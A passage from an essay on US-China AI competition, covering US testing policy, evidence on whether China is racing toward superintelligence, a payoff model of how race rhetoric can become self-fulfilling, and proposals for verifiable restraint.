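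These statements are fairly weak evidence on their own, since an official risks little by exaggerating a rival. But the same concern has affected policy. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Trump abruptly declined to sign the May draft over worries that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness. The government then shortened its own testing period, as a racing lab might.

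Still, the government did set up testing. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a secret benchmark to decide which models have advanced enough cyber capabilities to qualify. A developer may then give the government early access, and later release the model first to trusted partners that the developer and officials choose together. This is a real precaution against hackers, but it also gives government agencies early access to powerful tools, which a government trying to win a race would want. The testing therefore fits both the careful path and the racing one.

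The hotline with China is similarly ambiguous, because even governments that are racing each other want to prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack. During Xi Jinping's visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a line for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Within days, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety despite* (2026) reported that Trump had rejected wider cooperation on safety. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles for decades.

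The American government therefore seems willing to make small sacrifices to avoid accidents and misuse, but not to slow AI development. It is closer to the competitive path than one would guess from its testing programme.

### Is China racing?

Bessent's argument depends on the claim that China is racing. The evidence for this is mixed, partly because "racing" can mean several things. China could be trying to lead in AI generally, to use it throughout the economy, or to build superintelligence before the United States. Only the last would be the race that Bessent's warning implies.

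China's 2017 national AI plan set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" directive of August 2025 concentrates on adoption and sets a target of more than 70% penetration for AI agents and similar applications by 2027. Neither document describes a crash programme for superintelligence. A secret programme could exist, but it would need enormous numbers of advanced chips, which are hard to hide and scarce because of American export controls.

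Chinese law gives officials more control over releases than American law does. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots to the public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Much of this process concerns political content, so the rules are poor evidence that China worries about losing control of AI. But they show that a government determined to compete can still make companies wait for permission.

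The gap between Chinese and American spending on AI suggests that the two countries are not in an all-out race. Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI investors, promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, while the largest American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars every year. This evidence is quite limited, however, because Chinese companies might spend much more if they could buy all the chips they wanted, and a developer that is slow because it lacks chips is not on the careful path.

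The best evidence for the other side is what the companies say and do. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive described superintelligence as a goal in September 2025. Both companies also let others download their models, which makes more sense as a way to win users from a richer rival than as a government's attempt to keep a decisive weapon to itself.

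In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that there is little evidence that China is racing the United States to superintelligence. He considers the claim dangerous because it encourages Americans to hurry, resist regulation and give up on cooperation. People who believe in the race reply that Chinese companies state the goal openly, that China's government can direct them quickly, and that waiting for proof could mean finding out too late. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, sooner than American intelligence expected, which supports that last worry, but the Soviet lead in missiles that many Americans feared in the late 1950s turned out not to exist.

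Public evidence suggests that China's government wants AI used everywhere and wants independence from American chips, and that some Chinese companies would build superintelligence if they could. That makes a national race possible but doesn't show that one is under way. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in 2025, and the Chinese government might have changed its aims since then after watching American labs automate research. According to Open Magazine, China's public position in September 2026 was to promote cooperation and reject the idea that AI is a contest it must be stopped from winning. A country that was behind would have reason to take that position whatever it intended.

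### How talk of a race can start one

Mistaken talk about a rival can make itself true. Suppose each country would score 4 if both paced AI, 3 if it raced alone, 2 if both raced, and 0 if it paced while the other raced. If it thinks the other will race with probability $p$, it should pace only if

$$4(1-p)>3(1-p)+2p\quad\Rightarrow\quad p<\tfrac{1}{3}$$

An American official who thinks there is a 25% chance that China will race would choose not to race. After hearing enough speeches about China's ambitions, the same official might raise that estimate to 40% and choose to race. China would then see the United States racing and have good reason to race too, and the speeches would look like accurate predictions.

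This works only if each country prefers a shared slow pace to winning alone. If racing alone were worth 5, each should race whatever it expected its rivals to do, and talk would change nothing. So the argument over rhetoric depends partly on how governments compare those two outcomes. Bessent's remark doesn't settle it, because he was describing how bad losing would be, and losing is the worst outcome under either set of payoffs.

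Companies can contribute to the problem without meaning to speak for a government. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The military researchers consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power. If Chinese officials still think this way, they may take an American executive's talk of dominating the market as a statement of national policy.

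Even people who want to slow AI development sometimes use a version of the race argument. Amodei rejects stopping development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This is a competitor clause applied to countries. The argument may be right, but it makes the acceptable amount of caution depend on an estimate of China's progress, and such estimates have been badly wrong for other technologies.

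### What verifiable restraint would look like

A country can reassure a rival about how fast it is developing AI or about what it would do with that AI. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, is about the second kind of reassurance. They worry that an adversary might start a preventive war if it expected the United States to threaten its survival with AI.

The United States may not be able to reassure an adversary completely, but partial reassurance may be enough to avoid war. The adversary might doubt that AI can give any country the power to threaten it, that the United States is on track to get that power, or that Americans would use it that way. Suppose Chinese leaders give these three claims probabilities of 50%, 50% and 60%, each assuming the earlier ones are true. The overall probability of the threat is then 15%. If American promises and safeguards halve the third probability,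 the overall figure falls to 7.5%, which would be enough if China would risk war only above 10%. If China were already certain of the first two claims, the same measures would lower the overall figure only from 60% to 30%, still high enough for China to risk war.

Promises alone probably won't do much. Voters usually punish a president who breaks a public promise, but Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would do so if the promise was made to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from breaking it. They are more hopeful about "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it difficult or impossible to carry out the threat. Their options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behaviour, using hardware to keep AI from having certain capabilities, and changing who in government may use powerful systems and how. Some of the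 stronger options depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

At points in the Cold War, the United States deliberately gave up some power by arranging its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable instead of maximising its chance of winning a nuclear war. It did this for its own benefit, and restraint toward China could also serve American interests.

A state could do everything Patell and Guest suggest and still develop AI at full speed. To verify a slower pace, each government would need to know how many advanced chips the other had and whether it was using them to train more capable models. If inspectors could establish this once a month, a government could cheat for up to about a month before anyone noticed. The value of a month's lead could grow quickly if AI were doing most of the research. The hotline could carry a warning about an accident, but neither government could use it to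 count the other's chips.
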